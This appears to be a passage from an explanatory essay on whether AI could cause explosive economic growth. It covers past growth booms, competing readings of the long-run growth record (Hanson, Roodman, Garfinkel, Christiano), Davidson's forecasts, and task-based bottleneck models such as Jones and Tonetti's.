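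A country's growth in one decade was only weakly related to its growth in the next. Correlations between adjacent decades ranged from 0.24 to 0.36, so growth in one decade accounted for 6% to 13% of the variation in the next. The correlation between the 1970s and the 2000s was about zero. A country that grew 5 percentage points faster than average in one decade would typically grow only about 1.5 points faster than average in the next. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

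Pritchett and Summers then examined individual booms. They divided each country's history at the years when its growth rate changed most clearly, with at least eight years between breaks. The first break had to change growth by at least 2 percentage points. A later break needed a change of at least 3 points if it reversed the direction of the previous one, and at least 1 point if it continued it. They counted growth above 6% a year, about two standard deviations above the world average, as very fast.

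They found 28 such episodes, with a median length of nine years. This median is hard to interpret because the method can't isolate bursts shorter than eight years, and seven episodes were still going when the data ended. But very long booms were clearly rare. Only South Korea, with 29 years over two consecutive episodes, and Taiwan came close to China's 33 years.

Growth slowed after 19 of the 21 episodes that had ended. The median growth rate afterwards was 2.1%, almost exactly the world average. A country that grew at the median rate of 6.9% for nine years and then at 2.1% would end up about 50% richer than if it had grown at 2.1% throughout. The boom would raise its level of income but not its later growth rate. In Gabon, Jordan and Ecuador, however, income per person shrank after the booms.

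The Solow model fits few of these endings well, because it predicts a gradual slowdown as a country gets richer, whereas many booms stopped abruptly in countries that were still poor or middle-income. For example, Brazil's income per person grew by 5.2% a year from 1967 to 1980 and then hardly at all for 22 years. In Pritchett and Summers's estimates, fast growth predicted a slowdown much better than income did. A country with China's 2011 income but average growth had a 4.5% chance of a slowdown around that time. Growing as fast as China raised the chance to 14.4%, while raising income to $20,000 at average growth raised it only to 5.7%.

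They also suggest that political change can trigger a slowdown. In 21 of 22 cases where a country with above-average growth became much more democratic, growth then slowed, by a median of 3 percentage points. Regression to the mean could explain most of this. The median country in that group had been growing by 5% a year and would be expected to slow to about 2.9% even without political change.

### The forecast for China

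In 2014 most forecasters expected China to slow only mildly. The OECD had projected that income per person would grow 6.6% a year from 2011 to 2030. Pritchett and Summers instead put China's past growth and income level into an equation estimated from all countries, which predicted growth of 5.0% a year for 2013–23 and 3.3% for 2023–33. If growth had continued at its 2000–10 rate, it would have been 9.7% a year in both decades.

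China's actual growth in 2013–23 was 5.7% a year, according to FRED. The forecast was 0.7 percentage points too low, while extrapolation was 4 points too high. If these official data overstate Chinese growth, the forecast was closer still. The OECD's projection now looks out of reach, because it would require income per person to grow by nearly 9% a year from 2026 to 2030.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) made a more accurate forecast over a shorter period. In 2013 it forecast growth of 6.5% a year for 2014–18, and actual growth was 6.4%. Regression to the mean predicted growth over the decade well, but the IMF's knowledge of China was more useful for the first five years. China's growth also slowed gradually, without the abrupt drop that Pritchett and Summers considered a serious risk but not the most likely outcome.

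So far, growth in the second decade is above their forecast. Income per person grew by 5.1% in 2024 and, according to TMTPost's *China's Economy Grows 5% in 2025* (2026), by 5.1% again in 2025. Total GDP grew by 4.6% in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *China's economy grew 4.5% in Q3* (2026). If the whole year is similar, growth will have to slow to an average of about 2.6% from 2027 to 2033 for the forecast to be right.

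That would be a sharper slowdown than the IMF expects. In its October 2025 projections, listed in Statistics Times' *GDP Growth of China* (2026), total GDP growth falls to 3.4% by 2030. But some of the old sources of growth are already shrinking. Fixed investment fell 7.2% in the first nine months of 2026, and property investment fell 20.6%, according to Free Press Journal's *China GDP Growth Beats Estimates At 4.5% In Jul-Sep Quarter* (2026).

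### Growth with no leader to copy

The typical length of these catch-up booms is a poor guide to how long a boom would last in countries at the technological frontier, which have no leader to catch up with. Pritchett and Summers's evidence on regression to the mean has a similar limitation. They measured whether countries that outgrow the rest keep doing so, but a technology that raised growth everywhere would raise the mean itself, and their correlations don't show whether the mean would later fall back. The steady growth of rich countries doesn't settle this either. Extrapolating Denmark's growth before the First World War gives its 2010 income to within about 1%, but Denmark was already growing at close to the average rate.

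Diminishing returns to capital would still apply in countries at the technological frontier as long as machines needed workers to operate them. Machines that could do the workers' jobs would weaken that limit. Past cases are also a reason not to assume that a boom will continue just because nobody can see what would stop it. Pritchett and Summers were much more confident that China's growth would slow than they were about why or when.

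The booms are more direct evidence of how fast a modern economy can build and reorganise. Japan's total output grew by 10.1% a year in the 1960s, according to FRED's *Real GDP at Constant National Prices for Japan*. China's income per person rose more than sixteenfold between 1977 and 2010. Germany's stock of buildings and equipment grew by about 8% a year from 1950 to 1958, fast enough to double in nine years, based on FRED's *Capital Stock at Constant National Prices for Germany*. Reorganisation also mattered. A study of Italy's postwar boom that Crafts cites attributes only a sixth of the country's rapid TFP growth to technological change.

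These countries could copy proven designs and buy machinery from abroad, which a frontier economy could not do with a new technology. But they also depended on human builders and workers who needed time to learn new jobs, so their growth rates are not an upper limit for automated factories. The highest sustained rates, around 10% a year, were a third of the usual threshold for explosive growth.

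## Whether the long record shows separate steps or one accelerating curve

World output grew by about 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% soon after 1900, according to data used in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021). Between 2000 and 2021, researchers disagreed about how to interpret this record. Some saw a few long periods of steady growth with jumps between them. On this view, a speed-up ends when growth settles at a new, higher rate. Others thought growth had accelerated all along because a larger economy produces more ideas, which in turn make it grow faster. On that view, growth doesn't settle at a higher rate but keeps accelerating until something breaks this feedback.

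### Hanson's three modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, took the view that the record shows separate steps. He used 54 estimates of world output from two million BCE to 2000, most of them from a series by the economist Brad DeLong. He revised the paper several times in 2000, and the figures in the table come from the May version.

| Mode | Doubling time | Start of dominance | Doublings of world output |
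|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 |

Each mode grows at a constant rate, over a hundred times faster than the one before. Hanson combines an old mode of size x with a new one of size y by the formula

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The growth rate of the total is then an average of the two modes' growth rates, with weights x^a and y^a. If a is large, the bigger mode gets nearly all the weight, so the switch is sharp. If a is close to zero, the weights shift very slowly.

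Hanson estimates a at 2.4 for the switch to farming and 0.094 for the switch to industry. With these values, farming's weight rises from 10% to 90% in about 2,400 years, or fewer than three of its doubling times. Industry's weight takes about 430 years to rise as much, or nearly 70 of its doubling times. He suggests that farming replaced hunting quickly because the two competed for land and labour, whereas industry and farming helped each other. Better farming freed workers for factories, and factory methods improved farming.

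A simple sum of exponentials (a = 1) fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%. But it needs a fourth mode, with a 58-year doubling time, that Hanson found hard to interpret. In that version, industry doubles output every 15 years and has dominated since 1903. The best-fitting hyperbola had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004, though it had fewer adjustable numbers.

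Hanson's simplest explanation for why the faster modes didn't start earlier is that each needs an economy of some minimum size, density or level of technology. A new mode could also begin in a small sector long before it is visible in total output. For example, the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double.

### How long a fourth mode would last

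To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumed that it would differ from industry by as much as earlier modes had differed from their predecessors. In his preferred model, this gives a doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks, depending on which earlier jump he used. The sum-of-exponentials model gives a range from about two and a half weeks to four years. In the December 2000 version, Hanson says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days.

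Earlier modes lasted for roughly eight or nine doublings. If output doubled every 2.3 weeks, nine doublings would take less than 21 weeks and make the economy 512 times as large. Hanson also gives a slow case in which output doubles every two years and the mode lasts for twenty doublings, more than any before it. That mode would last forty years and multiply output about a million times.

In this scheme a mode normally ends because a faster one takes over, so growth never returns to its old rate. But Hanson thought the economy would very likely reach fundamental physical limits within a few decades of the next jump, so he did not expect the sequence to continue for long.

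He was less confident about when the jump would come. If industry had lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming, the preferred model would have put the start of the next mode in 1976 or 1996, before he wrote the paper. Other ways of counting gave dates between 2067 and 2120.

### Two more decades of data

The year 2020 in Hanson's table is the midpoint of a transition, when the old and new modes have equal weight, not the year when six-year doublings begin. *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* describes the economy as "slowly approaching" that pace. A six-year doubling requires growth of about 12% a year, and by Hanson's formula growth doesn't pass 10% until about 2200.

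For the years since he wrote, the formula predicts that growth would average a little over 5% a year between 2000 and 2019, doubling output in about 13 years, and would keep rising. World output actually took 19 years to double.

Part of this gap comes from the data. DeLong's series includes an extra quadrupling of output between 1800 and 2000 as a rough allowance for better and more varied products, which adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth. With the same allowance after 2000, output doubled in about 16 years. That is still slower than the preferred model implies, but close to the 15-year doubling time in the sum of exponentials.

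The difference matters for the forecast because Hanson's two-week figure depends on a full industrial growth rate that nobody has yet observed. If industry's true doubling time is the observed 19 years, the jump from farming was a factor of 48, and another jump of that size would give a doubling time of about five months. Nine doublings would then take between three and four years instead of 21 weeks. Even this assumes that the next jump will resemble the last one, and there have been only two jumps to compare.

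### Roodman's curve with random shocks

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, made the most careful statistical case for a single accelerating curve. Physicists and economists had fitted hyperbolas to population before. Roodman applied the idea to world output and allowed for luck, so that a plague or a lost invention could change all later history. In simplified form his model is

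growth rate of Y = sY^B + δ + random shocks

Y is world output, s reflects how much of it people reinvest, and δ allows for depreciation. B measures how strongly the economy's size affects its growth rate. It equals p − 1 in the general growth law, so growth is hyperbolic if B is above zero. Using data from 10,000 BCE to 2019, Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of output therefore raises the growth rate by almost half.

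He then simulated alternative histories from the same starting point. In his essay for Open Philanthropy, output reaches infinity by 3000 BCE in one of twenty simulated economies, while in others it has not done so by 5000 CE. The actual record mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 such runs. In simulations that start from output in 2019, the median date at which output reaches infinity is 2047, give or take 16 years, and the chance that growth never explodes is about 1 in 10^69.

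Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make an explosion possible but avoidable, and it made almost no difference.

The median date depends on the data:

| Data | Median year of infinity |
|---|---|
| Output from 10,000 BCE to 2019 (preferred) | 2047 |
| The same, with each figure lowered by its margin of error | 2050 |
| The same, with each figure raised by its margin of error | 2043 |
| Output from one million BCE, by decade after 1950 | 2041 |
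| Output from one million BCE, every year after 1950 | 2060 |
| Preferred series, ending in 2000 | 2031 |
| DeLong's series, ending in 2000 | 2022 |
| World population only | 2175 |

Errors in the ancient figures barely change the projected date of infinite output, but recent growth changes it a lot. Adding the years from 2000 to 2019 to the preferred series moved that date from 2031 to 2047, so it was 31 years away in 2000 and still 28 years away in 2019.

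### How the model treats the slowdown

Growth has repeatedly fallen short of Roodman's curve since the 1960s. According to Davidson, the model's median prediction for 2020 was growth of about 7%, roughly twice the actual average over the previous twenty years. The model has no mechanism for a lasting slowdown, so it treats the shortfall as a series of unlucky shocks.

Roodman checked how unusual each observation was by refitting the model using only earlier data. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of what the model predicted from data up to 1700. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile. According to Davidson, the four observations from 1990 to 2019 were all between the 20th and 30th percentiles.

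None of the recent observations is very improbable by itself. But the model assumes that shocks are independent, so high and low values shouldn't come in runs. The values were repeatedly high during industrialisation and then repeatedly low, as one would expect if growth made a large jump and then settled. Roodman accepts that the model leaves out something important about both periods.

The current slowdown might end in renewed acceleration, as earlier ones did, such as the one between 200 BCE and 1000 CE. But Davidson points out that the world economy grew only 1.7-fold during that earlier slowdown, compared with 5.4-fold between 1970 and 2020. The richest countries' economies have grown roughly exponentially since about 1900, expanding at least tenfold. If the pace of acceleration depends on the economy's size, slowdowns should be measured by how much the economy grows during them, and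 by that measure the current one is much longer than the earlier ones.

Davidson also built a version of the model in which future growth depends partly on current growth. Its median date for growth above 30% a year is 2082, compared with 2043 in Roodman's version. Its 80% range runs from 2035 to 2870, so the long record provides very little information about timing once the forecast takes current growth into account.

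### What anyone knows about growth before 1500

Most of the world population figures that economists use for ancient times come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Other published series rarely differ from one another by more than 30%, but this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because authors have copied and adjusted each other's numbers. A database for climate research lists an estimated margin of error of 25% for 1700, 75% for 1 CE and 100% for 10,000 BCE.

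The income estimates are even weaker. For 10,000 BCE, Roodman set income at $400 per person, a standard figure for bare subsistence. For dates before 1500 without an estimate, he assumed income rose and fell with population. In his series, world income per person therefore falls slightly between 1300 and 1400, although the Black Death raised incomes in Europe.

Hanson's hunting mode depends on just two population estimates from before 10,000 BCE. Roodman found that one of them, half a million people, seems to contain an arithmetic error, because the assumptions behind it imply 9.65 million. The long-run average is still about one doubling every 230,000 years, because the population grew from ten thousand to four million over two million years. But there are too few estimates to tell whether growth was steady.

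Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, argued that the evidence is too poor to show a hyperbola. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He also fitted world population up to 1700 to a model in which the growth rate is proportional to population raised to a power b. His estimates of b ranged from about −0.2 to 0.5. A b of zero would mean exponential growth, so the data are compatible both with no acceleration and with a feedback almost as strong as Roodman's.

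The evidence that population growth accelerated before 1500 depends heavily on the estimate for 1 CE. With 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in 1 CE and 425 million in 1500, population grew by 0.037% a year before 1 CE and 0.061% a year after. If the population in 1 CE was instead 231 million, which is well within the margin of error, both rates are 0.041% and the acceleration disappears.

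Garfinkel thinks a single transition around the Industrial Revolution, spread over a few centuries, fits the evidence at least as well as one accelerating curve. Farming societies got nearly all their energy from plants and animals, had little organised research, and moved goods and news slowly. Industrial societies differ in all these respects, so they may have a much higher maximum growth rate.

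The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that discarding the unreliable estimates for 1 to 1500 CE removes evidence for both sides. Those estimates are part of the evidence for acceleration, but they also include some of the slow growth that fits Roodman's curve worst. Without them, he argued, the hyperbola deserves more weight because it is the simpler theory. A sequence of three exponentials has more adjustable numbers, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. And after 1500, when the data improve, the growth rate rose over several centuries instead of jumping from one constant rate to another.

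Garfinkel answered that a slow transition would produce the same gradual rise, especially worldwide, since countries industrialised at different times. Maize and potatoes from the Americas also raised population elsewhere after 1500, a gain that could happen only once. Christiano objected that the many differences between farming and industrial societies make a sudden break less likely, unless something caused them all to change together. Garfinkel replied that they did change within the same few centuries, even if nobody has a satisfying explanation.

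Christiano is right that the single curve has the advantage of fewer parameters, but it also has to fit the twentieth century. Growth in the richest countries stopped accelerating around 1900, and the later rise in world growth came largely from other countries catching up. The step view predicts this. The single curve fits only if something stopped the feedback that had been accelerating growth.

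Christiano and Garfinkel disagreed more about the past than about the future. Christiano summarized what the long record implies about an approaching take-off as "maybe, maybe not", though he considered further acceleration the most likely outcome. Garfinkel thought the two readings of the record were about equally plausible and saw less reason to expect an explosion than many people had supposed.

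### Davidson's case for restarting the feedback

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, accepted that the feedback had stopped and asked whether AI could restart it. He attributed the stop to the fall in birth rates in rich countries from about 1880. AI systems able to do any human job would restore the link between output and the size of the workforce, because an economy can use extra output to build more of them.

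Ideas may also have become so hard to find that growth would have stopped accelerating anyway. An illustrative economy in Roodman's paper helps to separate the two explanations. Capital, people and skills each have a 30% weight in production, and a fixed stock of natural resources has the other 10%. Suppose first that capital, people and skills all grow in proportion to output. Ignoring constants, output Y then depends on technology A like this:

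Y = A × Y^0.9, so Y = A^10

If research spending is a fixed share of output, technology grows at a rate proportional to A^10 / A^β, where β again measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Growth accelerates as long as β is below 10. Roodman calculates from US data for 1930–2015 that β is about 4.

Suppose instead that population stays constant, so that only capital and skills, with a combined weight of 60%, grow with output. Y is then proportional to A^2.5, and the growth rate of technology is proportional to A^(2.5−β). With β still at 4, growth slows as technology improves. So for the same difficulty of finding ideas, growth can be explosive when the workforce expands with output and can gradually slow when it doesn't. If β were below 2.5, growth would have kept accelerating even without more people, so Davidson's explanation depends on both the fall in births and fairly steep diminishing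 returns.

Machines that could replace every worker would bring people's share of production back into the feedback loop. If they also replaced human skills, growth would accelerate for any β below 10. The result is weaker if machines can do most jobs but not all.

Davidson's argument depends only partly on the single-curve reading. He thinks that the ideas feedback probably played an important part in history and that the Industrial Revolution also involved a structural change. He argues that a theory of one-off steps gives less reason to expect another acceleration, but that it would have to explain why steps happened before and can't happen again in order to rule one out. Standard models of growth since 1900 also often predict explosive growth if capital can fully replace labour, whatever happened in ancient times.

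He gave a more than 10% chance that growth will exceed 30% a year at some point before 2100. He reached this figure by combining a more than 30% chance that sufficiently capable AI arrives in time with a more than one-third chance that it then causes explosive growth. The 10% is a minimum, and his actual estimate, given in an appendix, is about 30%. In a shorter post for Open Philanthropy, he gave at least a 25% chance that by 2100 the world economy will take around 50 years to double.

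Economists in the survey he cites were far more sceptical about fast growth. All of them thought it at least 90% likely that income per person would grow by an average of less than 5% a year until 2100. They were not asked about explosive growth or prompted to consider advanced AI.

Davidson expects any explosion to end, because an economy can't produce unlimited output from limited physical resources. Growth might first settle at a high exponential rate. Suppose machines do all the work and technology has reached its physical ceiling. Output is then proportional to capital, and

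growth rate = s × A_max − δ

Here s is the share of output that the economy reinvests, A_max is the most a unit of capital can produce in a year, and δ is the fraction of capital that wears out each year. Growth is 25% a year if capital produces its own value in goods every year, the economy reinvests 30% of output, and 5% of capital wears out. Growth could stay at that rate only until the economy ran short of the physical resources needed to build more capital.

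The boom could also end earlier if some jobs are still done by humans. Davidson's example is care work that people want other people to do. Everything else can grow explosively while care is a small part of spending, but care becomes a bottleneck once it makes up a large share of GDP. He thinks there is a less than 50% chance that some bottleneck prevents growth from ever reaching 30%, but he does not estimate how long an explosion would last.

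## Models in which bottlenecks make automation's boost temporary

In Davidson's care-work example, a boom ends because one slow activity comes to dominate the economy. Economists model such bottlenecks by dividing production into many tasks, each done by people or by machines. These models can produce a single jump in output, steady growth or explosive growth, depending on how fast machines take over tasks and whether they eventually do all of them.

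Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the approach to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In their model, growth can stay steady even when machines do nearly every task, because automated tasks become so cheap that they make up only a modest share of spending. Growth can explode if AI takes over every task in both production and research.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), William Nordhaus looked for signs that explosive growth was approaching. If computers could easily replace other inputs, falling computer prices should raise capital's share of income, and productivity growth should accelerate. Consumers should also devote a growing share of their spending to information goods. Most of these signs were missing from the US data, and he concluded that a singularity was not near.

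### What happens when some tasks become free

The basic equation for output is

Y^((σ−1)/σ) = a₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + a₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …

Y is total output, Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts of each task that the economy performs, and a₁ and a₂ are weights for each task's importance. The elasticity of substitution σ measures how easily one task can replace the other. If σ is below 1, the exponent is negative, so a task in short supply adds a large term to the right-hand side, which lowers output. The term for a task in unlimited supply falls to zero.

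The case σ = 0.5 is the easiest to picture, and Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese translation of his journal essay, uses it as an example. The exponent is then −1, and the equation works like adding up hours, as in the earlier example of design and testing. (Jones has been on leave from Stanford as a paid employee of Anthropic since the end of June 2026. He had finished the essay before the company approached him.)

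The general result takes two steps. Suppose some tasks account for a share s of all costs. In a competitive economy, s is also their share of the right-hand side of the equation. If machines make those tasks infinitely productive, their terms vanish, and the right-hand side shrinks to 1 − s of its old value. Undoing the exponent gives

new output / old output = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The table shows this ratio for several values of s and σ.

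| Share of costs that becomes free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (about the size of software) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3 in the March 2026 draft of their paper. They use the 33% case to represent AI doing all cognitive work, since labour earns about two-thirds of GDP and they treat half of that as cognitive. Output rises by only 18% (19% by their formula), even though a third of the economy now costs nothing to produce. The later journal essay gives a more pessimistic estimate. According to Conversable Economist, it has GDP rising by 19% when AI replaces half of all inputs rather than a third, which fits σ = 0.2.

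If the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.3, making 95% of the economy free multiplies output by 3.6. Spread evenly over twenty years, this gain would add about 6.6% a year to growth. Growth would then return to its old rate, but output would remain 3.6 times what it would otherwise have been. For the boost alone to reach 30% a year, the threshold for explosive growth, the whole gain would have to arrive within about five years.

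Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, recommend checking growth forecasts by converting them into levels. For example, growth of 16.6% a year for 15 years makes a country ten times as rich. If σ is 0.3, the formula implies that a tenfold gain requires 99.5% of the economy to become free.

But the formula understates the possible gain because it holds the output of the remaining tasks constant, as if the people who used to do the automated work did nothing afterwards. If AI took over cognitive work and those workers moved to the other jobs that need people, they might double the labour available there. In that case, if they were as good at the new jobs as the people already doing them, the same equation would give a gain of 48% instead of 19%. In the extreme case, everything the economy once used for the automated 95% moves into the last 5%, so each remaining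 task gets 20 times as much input and output rises 72-fold. The size of a temporary boom may depend as much on how easily workers can change jobs as on σ.

### One bottleneck after another

Automation could also continue in stages. For example, if each round makes half of the remaining economy free, the other half then accounts for all costs, so the next round can have the same effect. With σ at 0.3 and no movement of workers, each round multiplies output by about 1.35. The last two columns show growth in percent a year, ignoring all other sources of growth.

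| Round | Economy not yet free (%) | Output (start = 1) | Growth if every round takes 10 years | Growth if each round takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1.35 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 25 | 1.81 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 2.44 | 3.0 | 12.6 |
| 4 | 6.25 | 3.28 | 3.0 | 26.8 |

Halvings at a steady pace give exponential growth, and if they stop, growth returns to its old rate. If each halving takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into 20 years and growth is super-exponential, so a low σ doesn't rule out an explosion. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also finds that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if automation moves through the tasks fast enough.

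Jones and Tonetti's account of US history resembles the steady case. By their estimates, people did about 67% of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 19% in 2023, so the human share halved about every 40 years. They allow for displaced workers moving to other tasks, which raises the gain from each halving to a factor of 2.7. Automating 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year then raises the productivity of labour by about 2.4% a year, compared with an actual rise of 2.3% by their measure.

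Replacing a worker with a machine adds almost nothing to this growth at first, because a firm normally switches when the two cost the same and so saves nothing. The gains come later, as machines improve at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improve at theirs. Those gains fade unless machines also keep taking over new tasks.

### Jones and Tonetti's three endings

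To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop in which new ideas improve machines, which then take over more tasks in both production and research. They assume a research returns ratio of one third and population growth of 1% a year.

Jones and Tonetti run the model at two speeds. In the slower version, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as in US private business since 1950. In the faster version, the gap is 9.5 points, as in computer manufacturing since 1987, so the whole economy comes to behave like the computer industry. In both versions, people get better at their own tasks by 0.5% a year, a figure they chose by introspection.

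The long-run outcome depends on what happens to the last few tasks.

| Tasks that people still do in the long run | Labour's share of income | Growth in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 3%, permanently | Rises to 100% | Falls to about 0.5% a year |
| A share that shrinks towards zero but never reaches it | Stays at a little over 60% | Slowly approaches 19% a year (slower version) or explodes (faster version) |
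| None after some date | Falls to zero | Explodes |

If machines can never do the last 3% of tasks, growth ends up below its old rate. By then the automated tasks cost almost nothing, nearly all income goes to people doing the remaining work, and output can rise only as fast as those people become more productive. But the model's equations imply that reducing the share of tasks done by people from 19% to 3% would by itself multiply income per person by about 18, as much as 145 years of growth at 2%. A fall in growth to 0.5% after that gain would leave people much richer than the same fall today.

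The 0.5% figure also depends on the assumption that people's own skills improve slowly. If AI helped teachers and nurses become 1.5% better at their work each year without replacing them, growth would settle at 1.5%.

In the slower version, the three paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years, so growth figures from that period would not show whether the acceleration would end in near-stagnation or an explosion. Growth rises in all three, but only to 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been at a constant growth rate. If machines eventually do everything, income becomes infinite in about two centuries, according to *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's summary of a talk that Jones and Tonetti gave in February 2026.

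In the faster version, growth reaches 6% by 2030 and nearly 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones and Tonetti regard the two versions as extremes and expect the real path to mix them.

### How firm the 19% is

Jones and Tonetti summarise the feedback in one number, Φ. When total output grows by 1%, the extra research and automation that it pays for eventually raise output per person by Φ%. Total output grows at g + n, where g is growth per person and n is population growth. In the long run, then, g = Φ(g + n), which gives

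g = Φn / (1 − Φ)

A small error in Φ has a large effect on the long-run growth rate, g. With Φ at 0.95 and population growing by 1% a year, g is 19%, but it would be 9% if Φ were 0.9 and 49% if Φ were 0.98. If Φ is 1 or above, growth explodes.

They also give a rough formula for estimating Φ from data. It divides the automation rate by 1 − σ, adds the 0.5% improvement in people's skills, and divides the sum by total economic growth of 3%. The next table shows its estimates under different assumptions.

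| σ | Share of remaining tasks automated each year (%) | Φ | Long-run growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 0.88 | 7 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 0.98 | 41 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 | Explodes |

The second row uses the slower version's own inputs, but the shortcut still gives 41%, compared with 19% from the full calculation. Neither figure is a forecast. US data are compatible with growth settling slightly below its present rate, settling at a much higher one, or exploding.

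The automation rate is the least certain input because it comes from ChatGPT's estimates. Jones and Tonetti report that if the true rate was only half as high, the gap between how fast machines and people improve falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and most of their explanation of past growth no longer holds.

Other estimates have changed between versions of the work. In Balsinde's summary, machines improve 5 percentage points a year faster than people, and automation accounts for around half of past growth. In the draft a month later, the gap was 3.6 points, and automation accounted for 87% of growth in private business since 1950. By May, Jones was showing 13% growth in 2040 for the faster version, up from nearly 10%.

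The slow start in the other version changed less between February and May. The income gain by about 2060 was 19% in Jones's February slides, 13% in the March draft and 15% in his May slides. The start is slow partly because Φ is so close to 1 that the economy takes a very long time to approach its final growth rate. The model also starts from an economy in which machines have been taking over fewer than 2% of the remaining tasks each year, and nothing in the slower version changes that pace abruptly.

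### A surge from rapid automation

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) consider a much faster transition. They describe three ways AI could push growth above 30% a year, only one of which is a temporary surge.

In the first model, AI does all the work and higher output funds research that produces new ideas. Suppose output is proportional to A × K^b, where A is technology and K is the stock of machines, including AI workers. If the economy doubles both its machines and its research spending, the machines raise output by b doublings. New ideas eventually add about 0.32 of a doubling, using a standard estimate of the research returns ratio for the US economy. Growth accelerates if the total is above 1, so b must exceed 0.68. Growth could therefore still accelerate if land and other fixed inputs accounted for almost a third of production.

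The second needs no new ideas. If an AI system that can replace a worker is cheap enough, the economy can build millions of them, and each adds to the output that pays for the next. Growth settles at a higher exponential rate, since each AI worker adds a constant amount of output. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth exceeds 30% if the economy saves 20% of its output and an AI worker costs less than about $15,000. They estimated that computing hardware able to match a human brain already cost roughly that much in 2023, but software as efficient as the brain was still missing.

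The third is a large rise in output from automating a lot of work quickly, which they say could be temporary. They define explosive growth as a year in which world output is at least 30% above its previous peak, so a one-off rise concentrated in a few years would qualify even if growth then immediately returned to 2%. With σ at 0.3 and 95% of the economy becoming free, the gain would be large enough for about five such years, or sixteen if all the freed inputs moved to the remaining tasks.

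In "Explosive Growth from AI Automation: A Review of the Arguments", Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They are less confident about how fast automation would happen, how governments would respond, and whether scarce inputs such as land and energy would hold growth back.

*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a reply from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, instead predicts a dramatic but temporary acceleration, after which growth settles at a higher steady rate. It criticises the explosive result for depending on a knife-edge assumption, which is too harsh because growth accelerates for any b above 0.68. Its stronger point is that the estimate of 0.32 comes from human researchers in an economy that grows by a few percent a year, and could fall if millions of AI researchers used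 up the easier discoveries.

However, FAI's own forecast relies on work by the economist Thomas Philippon that poses a problem for it. Philippon argues that productivity rises by a fixed amount each year, and that this amount occasionally jumps when a major technology arrives. Suppose productivity starts at 100 and AI raises the yearly gain from 2 points to 4. Growth doubles from 2% to 4%, then falls back to 2% after 25 years, when productivity reaches 200, and continues to fall. On Philippon's view, then, AI would raise the percentage growth rate only temporarily.

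### Growth tied to computing power

In the models where people keep some essential tasks, human labour is the final bottleneck. Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) instead assumes that computers could do every valuable task given enough computing power. It divides work into bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which the economy can do without.

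As computing power becomes plentiful, the economy automates all the bottleneck work, because it is worth using computing power on any essential task that is scarce. People may keep some of the supplementary work, but their labour no longer limits output. In the long run, output grows in proportion to computing power, and labour's share of income falls towards zero, although people still earn wages.

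Output growth then settles at the growth rate of computing power. If firms can expand computing power by 20% a year, output eventually grows by 20% a year, but only by 5% if a shortage of chips or electricity slows the expansion to 5%. As in the two-sector example for industrial Britain, growth would rise as the fast sector takes over and then level off.

Hanson reached a similar result in a 2001 model that Erdil and Besiroglu describe. Growth in that model rises from 4.3% a year to about 40%, close to the rate at which computing capacity was improving.

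GATE, a simulation the research group Epoch AI released in 2025, combines several of these mechanisms. Investors pay for computing power, more computing power lets AI do more tasks, and the resulting output funds more investment. The tasks are complements, so those AI can't yet do limit the gains from automating the rest.

In a model like GATE, newly automated tasks add to growth only until AI can do all of them, so their contribution has to peak. If automation is fast, the peak could be high and brief. But total growth need not return to its old rate afterwards, because the economy can keep adding machines without running short of workers. Growth would fall a long way and stay low only if something else limited it, such as a ceiling on the efficiency of chips and algorithms or a shortage of land or energy.

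### The dispute over σ

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, were 1, making even one task free would make output infinite. Calculation has become nearly free without having that effect, so σ is probably below 1 for most economic activity, though it is harder to say how far below.

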